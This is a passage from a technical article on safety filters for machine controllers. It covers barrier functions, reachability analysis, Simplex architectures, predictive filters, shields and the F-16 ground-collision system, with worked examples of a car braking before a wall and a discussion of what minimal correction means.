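All of this assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer measures the state, issues a command and holds it until the next cycle. In the meantime, the car may lose more margin than the condition is meant to allow. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second with $\alpha=20$, and the car is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so that the margin $h$ is 2 m. If the network's command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², $h$ initially falls at 32 m/s. The condition allows up to 40 m/s, so the filter passes the command on. A tenth of a second later, $h$ is −1.2 m and the car can no longer avoid the wall.

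The discrete-time condition looks at the next state instead of the current rate of change:

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1 .$$

The margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ in each cycle, so at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ of it is left after $k$ cycles. For short cycles of length $T$, $\gamma$ corresponds to $\alpha T$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the car at 50 m and 20 m/s must brake at 2.48 m/s² or more, almost the same as the 2.5 m/s² from the continuous condition with $\alpha=1$. With $\gamma=1$, the filter accepts any command after which the car is still in its safe set, so the car no longer brakes early and gently.

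The filter now accounts for the whole effect of a command over one cycle, but $h(x_{k+1})$ is usually no longer linear in the command, so the admissible commands need not form a half-space. If a round pillar stands in the way of the robot whose command is its velocity, the continuous condition allows a half-plane of velocities, while the discrete condition excludes only a disc of velocities that would end the cycle too close to the pillar. A solver may then settle on a detour to the left when one to the right is shorter. The discrete condition also does not cover the motion between the start and end of a cycle, so with long cycles and a thin obstacle, it could allow a command that takes the robot straight through the obstacle. Adding a margin for the distance the robot can cover in one cycle prevents this. Nagumo's theorem does not help here because, as Wabersich and colleagues point out,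 it has no general counterpart in discrete time, where a system that moves in steps can cross a boundary without ever being on it.

Some machines move continuously but occasionally change abruptly, such as a walking robot when its foot hits the ground. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) combines conditions for the continuous motion with conditions for the abrupt changes. In the paper's example, a pendulum bounces off a wall, and the controller sets both the force during the swing and the strength of the rebound.

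### Where certificates come from

For the car, a physical argument is enough for the proof. Full braking makes $\dot h=-v+\tfrac v5\cdot5=0$, so every state in the safe set has a command within the limits that satisfies the condition. Such calculations give compact formulas, but they require someone who understands the machine and become difficult when several motions affect each other.

An intuitive choice of $h$ can also fail. Alan and colleagues consider a pendulum held upright by a motor at its base. Its angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\dot\theta$ should both stay small, so a natural candidate is $h=1-\theta^2/a^2-\dot\theta^2/b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ now stand for the largest permitted angle and speed. This function is not a valid CBF under their definition, which requires the condition to hold with strict inequality wherever the command has no immediate effect on $h$. When the pendulum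 is momentarily at rest at its largest permitted angle, the motor has no immediate effect on $h$, and the two sides of the condition are equal. Subtracting a further term, $\theta\dot\theta/(ab)$, makes the function a valid CBF for a suitable $\alpha$. The term lowers $h$ when the pendulum is moving away from the upright position, much as $v^2/10$ lowers the car's $h$ when the car is moving towards the wall.

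*Sum-of-squares programming* automates part of the search. If the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, the barrier condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on the safe set. Checking this directly is very hard in general. It is much easier to check whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, as $x^2-4x+5=(x-2)^2+1$ is, and a sum of squares can't be negative. Ames and colleagues note that a constant $\alpha$ makes the search for a barrier function a convex problem, which solvers handle reliably. This holds when the controller is already fixed. If the controller is also unknown, the condition multiplies the two unknowns together, and programs typically fix one while they solve for the other. The method produces a proof, but it can miss valid certificates, and the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. For polynomials of degree four, the solver works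 with a 6 × 6 matrix if the state has two variables and a 91 × 91 matrix if it has twelve.

Reachability analysis can also supply a certificate. Its *value function* gives, for each state, the smallest distance to the failure set that the system will ever have under the best possible control. For the car this is $d-v^2/10$, the distance left when it stops under full braking, so the car's certificate is also its reachability value. In general, the value is non-negative exactly on the largest safe set and never decreases under the best command, so it satisfies the barrier condition for every $\alpha$ wherever it is smooth. It may have kinks, where the gradient does not exist and the filter needs special treatment.

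Wabersich and colleagues compare a hand-made certificate with a computed one on a pendulum with a weak motor. The constraints permit angles up to 0.3 radians and speeds up to 0.6 radians per second. To respect the motor's limit, they had to shrink the hand-made safe set until it covered less than a fifth of this range. The safe set computed by reachability analysis is considerably larger. Computing it on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on a laptop. With six state variables and 100 points for each, the grid would have a trillion points.

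A filter that uses a certificate evaluates $h$ and its gradient only at the current state, then does a few multiplications or solves a small optimization problem. But whoever proposes the certificate has to show that each of the infinitely many states in the safe set has an admissible command within the machine's limits. Wabersich and colleagues regard how to find CBFs in a principled way under input limits as an open research question. Many researchers now train neural networks as certificates, and these also need a proof.

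## How do filters that switch or plan ahead intervene?

If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, a barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ immediately brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. A filter that switches at the last moment lets the same command through for about 0.4 seconds. By then the car is moving at 20.4 m/s and is 41.7 m from the wall, which is its stopping distance. The filter then brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops at the wall about four seconds later.

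To wait this long, the filter needs a way to detect the edge of the safe set. Some methods compute this boundary in advance for all states. Others check in every cycle that the machine still has a safe plan, without computing the boundary.

### Working backwards from failure

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set in advance. It starts from a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as the car's distance to the wall. The value function $V(x)$, used earlier as a source of certificates, is the smallest margin the system will ever have starting from $x$ under the best commands and, if the model includes disturbances, the worst disturbances.

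Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs considered how close the pursuer gets to the evader, rather than whether it catches the evader, which gives both sides a number to optimise. In a safety problem, the controller is the evader and the disturbance is a pursuer trying to steer the system into the failure set.

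The computation runs backwards in time from a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$V_H(x)=g(x),\qquad V_k(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d\in\mathcal D}V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The program finds the worst disturbance for each command, then picks the command with the best worst case. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, so a system that has already failed is not rated safe because of its future.

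A coarse version of the car example can be worked through by hand, with distance in whole cells and speed in cells per step. In each step, the controller lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then advances by its new speed. Distance 0, right at the wall, is allowed, but a negative distance is a crash. Suppose the car is two cells from the wall at speed 3.

- With no steps left, the value is the present distance, 2.
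- With one step left, the best command is to brake, which brings the car to distance 0 at speed 2. The value is 0.
- With two steps left, the car brakes twice and ends up one cell inside the wall. The value is −1.

Looking further ahead changes nothing, because the car then stops. So this state is unsafe.

A computer repeats this for every state until the values stop changing, which according to Hsu and colleagues typically takes finitely many steps. The states with $V\ge 0$ form the largest safe set. The best command in each state also gives a fallback policy $\pi^*$, so the designers don't have to invent one. The filter then follows a simple rule:

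$$\varphi(x,u)=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ge 0 \text{ for all } d\in\mathcal D,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A least-restrictive filter that runs ten times a second passes the command to accelerate at 1 m/s² four times. Passing it a fifth time would make the value negative, so the filter brakes fully, and the car stops 30 cm short of the wall. If a network's commands keep driving the system towards the boundary, such a filter can switch back and forth rapidly, which is called chatter.

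The computed $V$ is only approximate, so Wabersich and colleagues switch slightly before it reaches zero. They use a buffer of 0.02 for their pendulum with a weak motor.

The memory and computation the method needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For six variables with 100 grid points each, storing one four-byte number per point takes four terabytes, and the program must update every number at each step of the recursion. A standard quadrotor model has twelve variables. To reduce these demands, engineers can sometimes split a system into parts and analyse each separately, or train a neural network to approximate $V$.

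### A trusted controller in reserve

To use Simplex, an architecture Sha and colleagues designed for upgrading control software, engineers write a simple baseline controller and prove in advance from which states it can keep the machine safe. These states need not make up the largest safe set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls them the *recoverable region*. In its example, a rover's baseline controller brakes fully, so the region matches the car's safe set. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's command would take the rover out of this region within one time step.

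The module can check this by simulating one step. If the model includes disturbances, the module has to compute all the states the rover might reach in that step. Another method needs less computation but makes the filter more cautious. It ignores the actual command and switches whenever some command could take the state across the boundary in one step. If the car could accelerate as hard as it brakes, it could lose about 4 m of margin in a tenth of a second at 20 m/s. The module would therefore have to take control 44 m from the wall, even if the network was about to brake.

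According to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. The car, for example, would stay parked at the wall. They propose two rules for handing control back. The module can simulate the advanced controller for some time and return control if it would not need to override again, or it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The choice of rule does not affect safety, since the module still checks every command, but a good rule avoids frequent switching.

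Proving that the baseline controller is safe is the difficult part. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, engineers can compute the baseline controller and the switching rule with standard optimisation software. Nonlinear machines have no such direct method.

### Checking plans instead of controllers

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues remove the need to verify the baseline controller by having a decision module check each plan the controller produces. CPS are cyber-physical systems, or physical machines under computer control.

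A plan here is a finite list of commands, and the machine repeats the last one forever. The plan is *permanently safe* from a given state if following it never leads to a failure, whatever disturbances allowed by the model occur. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command.
3. The decision module checks whether the plan is permanently safe. If it is, the module stores it in place of the old plan. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
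4. The module applies the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

Suppose the car is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the network proposes zero acceleration. The baseline controller completes the plan by adding full braking until the car stops. This plan stops the car exactly at the wall, so the module stores it and applies the first command, zero acceleration. A tenth of a second later, at 40 m, the network proposes zero acceleration again. The new plan would stop the car beyond the wall, so the module rejects it and applies the next command of the stored plan, which is full braking.

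If the baseline controller has a bug and accelerates instead of braking, its plans fail the check and the car follows the last plan that passed. The bug can make the car stop too early, but it can't cause a crash. The same applies if the controller hangs or the check takes too long, because the module stops waiting after a set time and continues with the stored plan.

By the safety theorem, a system that starts with a permanently safe plan never fails, whatever the two controllers output, as long as the module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof relies on the stored plan always being permanently safe from the current state. After the system carries out the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

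A module that rejects every new plan also satisfies this theorem, but it makes the advanced controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. It states that the machine always receives the advanced controller's own command under three conditions:

- Every command from the advanced controller is *recoverable*, meaning that a permanently safe plan exists from the state that follows.
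- The baseline controller finds a permanently safe plan starting with the proposed command whenever there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

Few real planners and checkers will meet the second and third conditions. Whenever the baseline controller fails to find a safe plan that exists, the module overrides a harmless command. Disturbances make the first condition more demanding, because a single list of commands must work for all of them. A driver in gusty wind can stay in lane by steering against each gust, but no list of steering angles fixed in advance would keep the car there. A command can therefore fail this test even though it is harmless when a controller reacts to the gusts.

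### From twelve robots to fifteen aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and must reach the opposite side. They limited the computing effort of both controllers so that they sometimes produced unsafe commands. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7. For seven robots with noisy sensors or disturbed motion, computing all possible future positions took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

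The module must check safety for all time after a plan ends, but its test for the robots has a gap. It accepts a plan if the robots' straight-line paths from the end of the plan do not cross. Two robots could pass this test while travelling on parallel lines one unit apart, with the faster one behind, and the faster robot would then come within one unit of the other as it overtook. In the experiments, the backup plans sent the robots outwards in different directions, which makes this unlikely, but the theorem requires a test that rules it out.

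In the second study, groups of simulated F-16 fighters fly towards each other from the edge of a circle. The advanced controller steers every aircraft straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The baseline controller uses neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Nobody had proved these networks safe, and most analysis had covered only two aircraft at a time, but the researchers applied them to whole groups.

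With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet (53 m) of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. With black-box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft collided under the networks alone. Under black-box Simplex, they stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and crossed in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

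In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, which is safe but required long detours. Under black-box Simplex, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet of each other and flew closer to the straight lines that the advanced controller commanded.

These results hold for a simulation in which the model is exact. Computing time is also a concern. The module makes a decision every two seconds, and a laptop simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. Between decisions, the laptop can simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for fifteen, unless each aircraft has its own processor.

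### Letting the filter search for the plan

Black-box Simplex accepts or rejects a plan that another program has made. A *predictive safety filter*, a design by Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger, searches for the plan itself and chooses one whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed command. In every cycle it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \|u_{\text{nom}}-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\notin\mathcal F,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in S_{\text{term}},$$

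where $x_0$ is the current state, $\mathcal U$ contains the commands the machine can carry out and $N$ is the number of steps the filter looks ahead. The *terminal safe set* $S_{\text{term}}$ is a small set that the designers already know to be safe. For the car, it can consist of all parked positions short of the wall. Only the first command appears in the objective. The others need not be efficient or comfortable, since they serve only to show that the machine can still reach the terminal set.

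The filter applies the first command and then solves the problem again, so the car can keep driving as long as it could still park.

Wabersich and colleagues prove by induction that once the filter has found a plan, it has one in every later cycle. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan still leads into the terminal set. The filter can then complete the plan again by adding one command that keeps the machine there. For the car, the added command keeps it parked. If the solver fails to find a new plan in time, the filter can apply this extended plan.

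Mehmood and colleagues object that optimisation-based filters become unsafe when the solver finds no solution or a poor one. This objection applies to filters without a stored plan. A predictive filter that stores a plan and checks each new one before using it has almost the same protection as black-box Simplex.

The number of steps $N$ determines which states the filter can certify. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the horizon is three seconds, it can stop within the horizon only from 15 m/s or less. The filter would then limit the car to that speed even if the wall were a kilometre away. To certify a speed of 20 m/s, the filter needs a horizon of at least four seconds. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that the certified region grows with the horizon until it matches the largest safe set.

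With a long horizon, the car behaves almost as it does under the least-restrictive switch. The predictive filter passes the network's command of +1 m/s² for four cycles. In the fifth, it brakes at about 4.3 m/s², the gentlest braking that leaves the car able to stop in time, and from then on it brakes at 5 m/s². The filter looks ahead to check safety but minimises only the change to the present command, so it does not brake early to avoid a larger change later. If the designers know the nominal controller's future commands, they can include them in the objective.

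If a disturbance pushes the machine off the plan, the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. In *tube* methods, the filter therefore plans with an enlarged failure set, a smaller terminal set and a narrower range of commands, so that a second controller can correct deviations without causing a failure. If the filter plans with 4.5 m/s² of the car's 5 m/s² of braking and keeps the rest for corrections, the car needs 44 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s.

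*Model predictive shielding* is a simpler design that uses no optimisation. The designers choose a fixed fallback policy, and the filter simulates the machine carrying out the proposed command and then following the fallback. If the simulation ends in the terminal set without a failure, the command passes. Otherwise the machine follows the fallback, which passed the same test in an earlier cycle.

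A poor fallback makes this filter intervene earlier than necessary. If the car's fallback brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s², it needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter takes control when the car is 100 m from the wall. Hsu and colleagues note that the method becomes the least-restrictive filter when it uses the largest safe set as the terminal set and the best policy as the fallback.

### Shields for systems with finitely many states

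The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues need a finite model of the system, and the coarse car can serve as one. To build the car's shield, a program first discards every state in which the car has hit the wall. It then discards every state from which all three actions lead to a discarded state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. The first round of this step discards distance 0 at speed 2, and the second discards distance 2 at speed 3.

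This is the reachability recursion, except that each state is labeled "safe" or "unsafe" instead of being given a margin. If the environment can also act, an action counts as safe only if every response the model allows leads to one of the remaining states. For the car, the remaining states at speed $v$ are those with a distance of at least $v(v-1)/2$ cells.

The finished shield works like a table of allowed actions. When the car is six cells from the wall at speed 3, it may brake or keep its speed but not accelerate. At four cells and the same speed, it must brake.

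Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to enforce its specification and to interfere minimally, which means restricting the learner as rarely as possible. At six cells, for example, the shield must allow both braking and keeping speed. The definition covers which actions the shield blocks, not how far the replacement is from the original. Many finite systems have no natural measure of that distance, since neither "wait" nor "turn left" is obviously closer to "turn right". One solution is to have the controller rank its actions and the shield apply the highest-ranked action that is allowed.

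Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, which engineers write in *temporal logic*. A rule might require the car to brake for at least three steps once it starts. Whether an action obeys this rule depends on what happened before, so the program adds a counter to the state. A counter with three values triples the number of states.

A shield interferes minimally only according to its model. If the coarse model of the car uses cells 5 m long, the shield must treat the car as being at the end of its cell nearest the wall, so it will sometimes block a harmless action. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the number of states grows in the same way as the grid for the value function.

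### A filter in service: the F-16

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a filter that overrides the pilot. It prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an intact aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an account from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that such accidents cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

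*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), written by engineers at the manufacturer and the laboratory, describes the system. The Air Force had tried warnings first. Warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Warnings also could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. An automatic system does not need to allow time for the pilot to react, so it can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

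The design has three requirements, in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two requirements. A filter built on the safety theorem reverses this order, guaranteeing safety first and then limiting interference. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* gives a practical reason for the F-16's order: pilots switch off a system that constantly interferes, and so lose its protection. An unnecessary pull-up can also distract or disorient them.

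The timing of the override works much like model predictive shielding. The fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. In every cycle the computer predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started this manoeuvre now. A second program uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to select an area ahead of the aircraft, usually fan-shaped. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and builds a simple profile of the ground from the highest point in each strip. If the predicted path touches this profile, the system starts the manoeuvre.

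With an exact prediction and an exact profile, this would be slightly too late. Using the highest point of each strip provides some margin.

The height at which the system takes over depends strongly on how the aircraft is flying. At 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 200 m of height. If the aircraft first needs two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 250 m.

Separate monitors check the health of the components and determine whether an automatic recovery would be safe. The pilot can also override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The filter therefore lacks the final control over every command that the safety theorem requires.

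The test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Griffin and colleagues report that the tested system could have prevented all past F-16 accidents of this kind that happened with the landing gear up.

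Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the pilot woke and pulled harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Neither count has a date, and both come from organisations that developed the system. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still extending it.

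### Knowledge, computing time and certified region

All four approaches need a model of the machine and a description of the failure set. They differ in what else the designers must supply and in when most of the computation happens.

| Method | Further knowledge needed | Computing in advance | Computing in each cycle | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | None | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Look up a value | Largest safe set, apart from numerical error |
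| Simplex | A proven baseline controller, or in the black-box version a test for permanent safety and a safe first plan | A proof, or very little in the black-box version | Check one step, or a whole plan | States from which the baseline controller can recover, or finds a safe plan |
| Predictive filter | A terminal safe set | Small | Solve an optimisation problem over $N$ steps | States from which the machine can reach the terminal set in $N$ steps |
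| Shield | A finite model that covers the machine's real behaviour | Grows with the number of states | Look up the allowed actions | Largest safe set of the finite model |

A filter with a larger certified region usually interferes less. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with a nominal controller that commanded full torque in alternating directions for six seconds, and added up how much each filter changed the commands. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps (one second) ahead changed them least, and one that planned only two steps ahead changed them most. The 20-step filter's region was slightly larger than the one from reachability analysis, which excluded some states as a buffer against numerical error. But the predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation while the pendulum was moving.

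A computed value function also lets engineers inspect the whole safe set before the machine starts. With a predictive filter, they must solve the filter's optimization problem for each state they want to check.

Some robots combine methods to get around these limits. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot on which a predictive filter plans where to place the feet so that each lands on firm ground, and a faster barrier filter enforces the same constraints between plan updates.

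## In what sense is a correction minimal?

A barrier filter, a last-moment switch and a predictive filter can all claim to change the nominal controller's commands as little as possible, yet they brake the same car at different times and with different force. "As little as possible" has at least five meanings in the literature:

- Smallest present change: among the commands admissible now, the filter applies the one closest to the nominal command.
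- Fewest overrides: over a whole run, the filter changes the command in as few control cycles as it can.
- Smallest summed change: the filter minimises the *intervention cost* of the whole run, usually the sum of the squared changes.
- Smallest loss of task value: the filter applies the admissible command after which the task can still go best.
- Largest set of free commands: in every state, the filter passes each command after which some policy could still keep the system safe.

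A filter that makes the smallest change to the present command always leaves admissible commands unchanged, since no change is smaller than zero. This property is called *pass-through*. A filter that minimises the summed change or the loss of task value may alter an admissible command. A filter with pass-through can still be restrictive. For example, a filter that admits only full braking has pass-through because it leaves that command unchanged.

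The fifth sense describes the least-restrictive filter, which Hsu and colleagues also call "perfect". This sense does not specify what the filter applies in place of an inadmissible command. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) approximates such a filter by sampling. In each cycle, the filter predicts the state that follows the nominal command and tests several command sequences from that state. If the best sequence is safe, the filter passes the nominal command and stores the sequence. Because a finite sample can miss a safe sequence, the filter may sometimes block a harmless command, and the guarantee on its restrictiveness is only probabilistic.

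### Four ways to stop at the wall

Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with 20 m to spare, and the network always proposes zero acceleration. The table compares four ways of braking. The last column gives the squared change to the proposed acceleration, integrated over time, in m²/s³.

| Filter | First change | Largest change | Time spent overriding | Summed squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
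| Full braking at the last moment | 0 | 5 m/s² | 4 s | 100 |
| Barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 4.7 m/s² | 5 s, then a slow creep | 82 |
| Steady braking from the start | 3.3 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | 6 s | 67 |
| Smallest summed change | 4.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 9 s | 59 |

The barrier filter makes the smallest change its condition allows at every moment, which is no change at 60 m from the wall. Its total is still 38% above the lowest possible. The filter with the lowest total makes the largest first change and acts for the longest time. It brakes at $2v^2/(3d)$, where $v$ is the speed and $d$ the distance to the wall, and eases off as the car slows.

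Squaring the changes also affects the ranking, because it penalises one hard correction more than several gentle ones. Without squaring, all four totals would be the same, since each filter has to remove 20 m/s of speed.

Which correction has the highest task value depends on what the car is being used for. If the wall is a loading dock and the car should get there quickly, last-moment braking is best, because the car arrives after 5 seconds instead of 9. If the car carries passengers who dislike hard braking, steady braking is better.

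Last-moment braking also has the shortest override time, since brakes that decelerate a vehicle at 5 m/s² need at least 4 seconds to stop it from 20 m/s. But a filter that overrides only when necessary does not always make the fewest overrides. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and its controller chooses a crowded aisle over an empty one. Both choices are safe, so the least-restrictive filter passes the command. It may then have to override ten times among the shoppers, which one override at the junction would have avoided.

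### Units and weights

When a command has several components, the closest admissible command depends on how the filter measures distance. Suppose the nominal command is $(1,1)$ and the constraint is $u_1+u_2\le 1$. The filter has to take away 1 in total and must decide how to divide this between the components. It minimises

$$w_1(u_1-1)^2+w_2(u_2-1)^2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights. For this constraint, the solution divides the reduction in inverse proportion to the weights. Equal weights take 0.5 from each component and give $(0.5, 0.5)$. If changes to $u_1$ weigh four times as much, the filter takes 0.2 from $u_1$ and 0.8 from $u_2$, which gives $(0.8, 0.2)$.

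Other measures of the change can give different answers. Minimising the largest single change also gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, but changing as few components as possible gives $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. If the filter adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, every way of dividing the reduction is equally good.

Changing units has the same effect as changing weights. If an engineer records $u_1$ in units half as large, its numbers double and their squares quadruple. The filter then applies $(0.8, 0.2)$ in the original units instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$, although nothing about the machine has changed. In a car that can avoid an obstacle by braking or steering, switching the steering angle from radians to degrees makes the same steering change weigh about 3,300 times as much. A filter that used to steer around obstacles may then brake for them instead.

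Designers therefore need to choose the weights deliberately, for example by dividing each component by its range. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) starts from a predictive filter that has a weight matrix for this purpose. In the more general setting of Jirwankar and colleagues, commands belong to spaces that may have no measure of distance, so designers have to supply a cost function before a filter can minimise anything.

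The weights do not affect safety, because every candidate is admissible however far it is from the nominal command. They also do not affect which commands pass. For a command with a single component, like the car's acceleration, they make no difference.

### Weighting changes by what they cost the task

One way to choose the weights is by how much each change would harm the task. Reinforcement learning measures this with the *action-value function* $Q(x,u)$, the total reward expected if the controller issues command $u$ in state $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The filter could apply the admissible command with the highest $Q$. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, attribute this approach to Sebastien Gros, Mario Zanon and Alberto Bemporad. They point out that $Q$ can have several peaks, so finding the best admissible command may take too long for a control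 loop.

Lin and Xu use only the curvature of $Q$ at the nominal command. If $Q$ falls off steeply when $u_1$ changes and gently when $u_2$ changes, the filter should mostly change $u_2$. They set the weight matrix to

$$W(x)=-\nabla_u^2Q(x,u_{\text{nom}}),$$

the matrix of second derivatives with its sign reversed. The filter then minimises $(u-u_{\text{nom}})^\top W(x)(u-u_{\text{nom}})$ over the admissible commands. With linear constraints this is still a quadratic program, like the one in an ordinary barrier filter, and admissible commands still pass unchanged.

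In the example with the nominal command $(1,1)$, suppose that

$$Q=Q_{\max}-\tfrac12\left[4(u_1-1)^2+(u_2-1)^2\right].$$

The curvature gives weights of 4 and 1, so the filter applies $(0.8, 0.2)$ and loses 0.4 of task value. The command $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a smaller straight-line distance, 0.71 instead of 0.82, but loses 0.625 of task value.

When $Q$ is exactly quadratic, as here, the weighted correction is the best admissible command. Otherwise the loss compared with the best command is at most

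$$\frac{L_2D^3}{3\mu^3},$$

where $L_2$ limits how fast the curvature changes from one command to another, $D$ limits the size of the correction in the weighted measure, and $\mu^2$ is the least curvature in any direction. Because of the cube, halving $D$ divides the bound by eight. The result says little about large corrections, which are the ones that can harm the task most.

Both results require the nominal command to maximise $Q$ when there are no constraints. A mediocre network's commands do not, so $Q$ increases in some direction away from them, and the curvature alone does not show which one. A filter that maximised $Q$ directly would change the network's commands even when they were safe, and so would take over the task.

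$Q$ may also be wrong for the purpose. Lin and Xu estimate it offline from recorded states, commands and rewards, so their bound includes an extra term for errors in the estimated curvature. The learning step also assumes that the controller can pick any command in the next state, admissible or not, so the resulting $Q$ ignores later corrections. For example, if a car is heading for a wall, $Q$ could include rewards that lie behind the wall.

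Lin and Xu tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables and four rotor commands. Near the obstacle, the weighted filter tracked the reference path more closely than one with equal weights, and it required a similar amount of computation. Lin and Xu took the nominal commands from a predictive controller and fitted $Q$ separately, so the condition on the nominal command held at best approximately. The barrier constraint also had a slack variable, so the simulation did not enforce it strictly.

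To use this method, the filter's designers have to know what the controller is rewarded for so that they can choose the correction, though they can prove safety without knowing it.

### Optimal for which cost?

The ordinary barrier filter minimises the change at each moment separately. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, calls this "myopic" and shows that the filter is not optimal over an unlimited time, but that multiplying its correction by two or more makes it so.

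Krstic's simplest example amounts to a robot whose command $u$ is its speed towards a wall at distance $d$. With $\alpha=1$, the two filters are

$$u=\min(u_{\text{nom}},\,d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=\min(u_{\text{nom}},\,2d-u_{\text{nom}}).$$

If the robot is 1 m from the wall and the nominal command is 2 m/s, the ordinary filter slows the robot to 1 m/s, while a filter that doubles the correction stops it. At 0.5 m, with the same command, the ordinary filter slows the robot to 0.5 m/s, while the doubled correction makes it back away at 1 m/s. Both filters leave the same commands unchanged, because doubling a correction of zero has no effect.

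The doubled correction maximises

$$d(\infty)+\int_0^\infty\left(\min(d,u_{\text{nom}})-\frac{(u-u_{\text{nom}})^2}{4\max(0,\,u_{\text{nom}}-d)}\right)dt .$$

The first term rewards the robot's final distance from the wall, the second rewards its distance along the way, and the third penalises changes to the command. When the nominal command is admissible, the denominator is zero and any change carries an infinite penalty. The further the command exceeds the limit, the smaller the penalty per unit of change.

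We can check the claim by replacing $d(\infty)$ with the starting distance minus the integral of $u$. If the nominal command exceeds the limit by $k=u_{\text{nom}}-d$ and the filter changes it by $e$, the integrand simplifies to $-(e+2k)^2/(4k)$. This is never positive, and it is zero only when $e=-2k$, twice the ordinary correction.

The method is called *inverse* optimality because it starts with the filter and constructs a cost for which that filter is optimal. Krstic argues that the cost is meaningful because it rewards both safety and closeness to the nominal command. But because the cost is constructed to fit the filter, optimality does not show that the filter interferes less. If the robot starts 2 m from the wall and the nominal command stays at 2 m/s, after half a second the ordinary filter has reduced the speed by 0.8 m/s and the doubled one by 1.3 m/s. The doubled filter's reduction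 remains larger from then on. Krstic accepts this and describes the new filters as conservative.

### Adding up the changes over a run

A filter can also minimise the summed change directly. The standard predictive filter plans many steps ahead but counts only the change to the first command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count the changes over the next $M$ steps:

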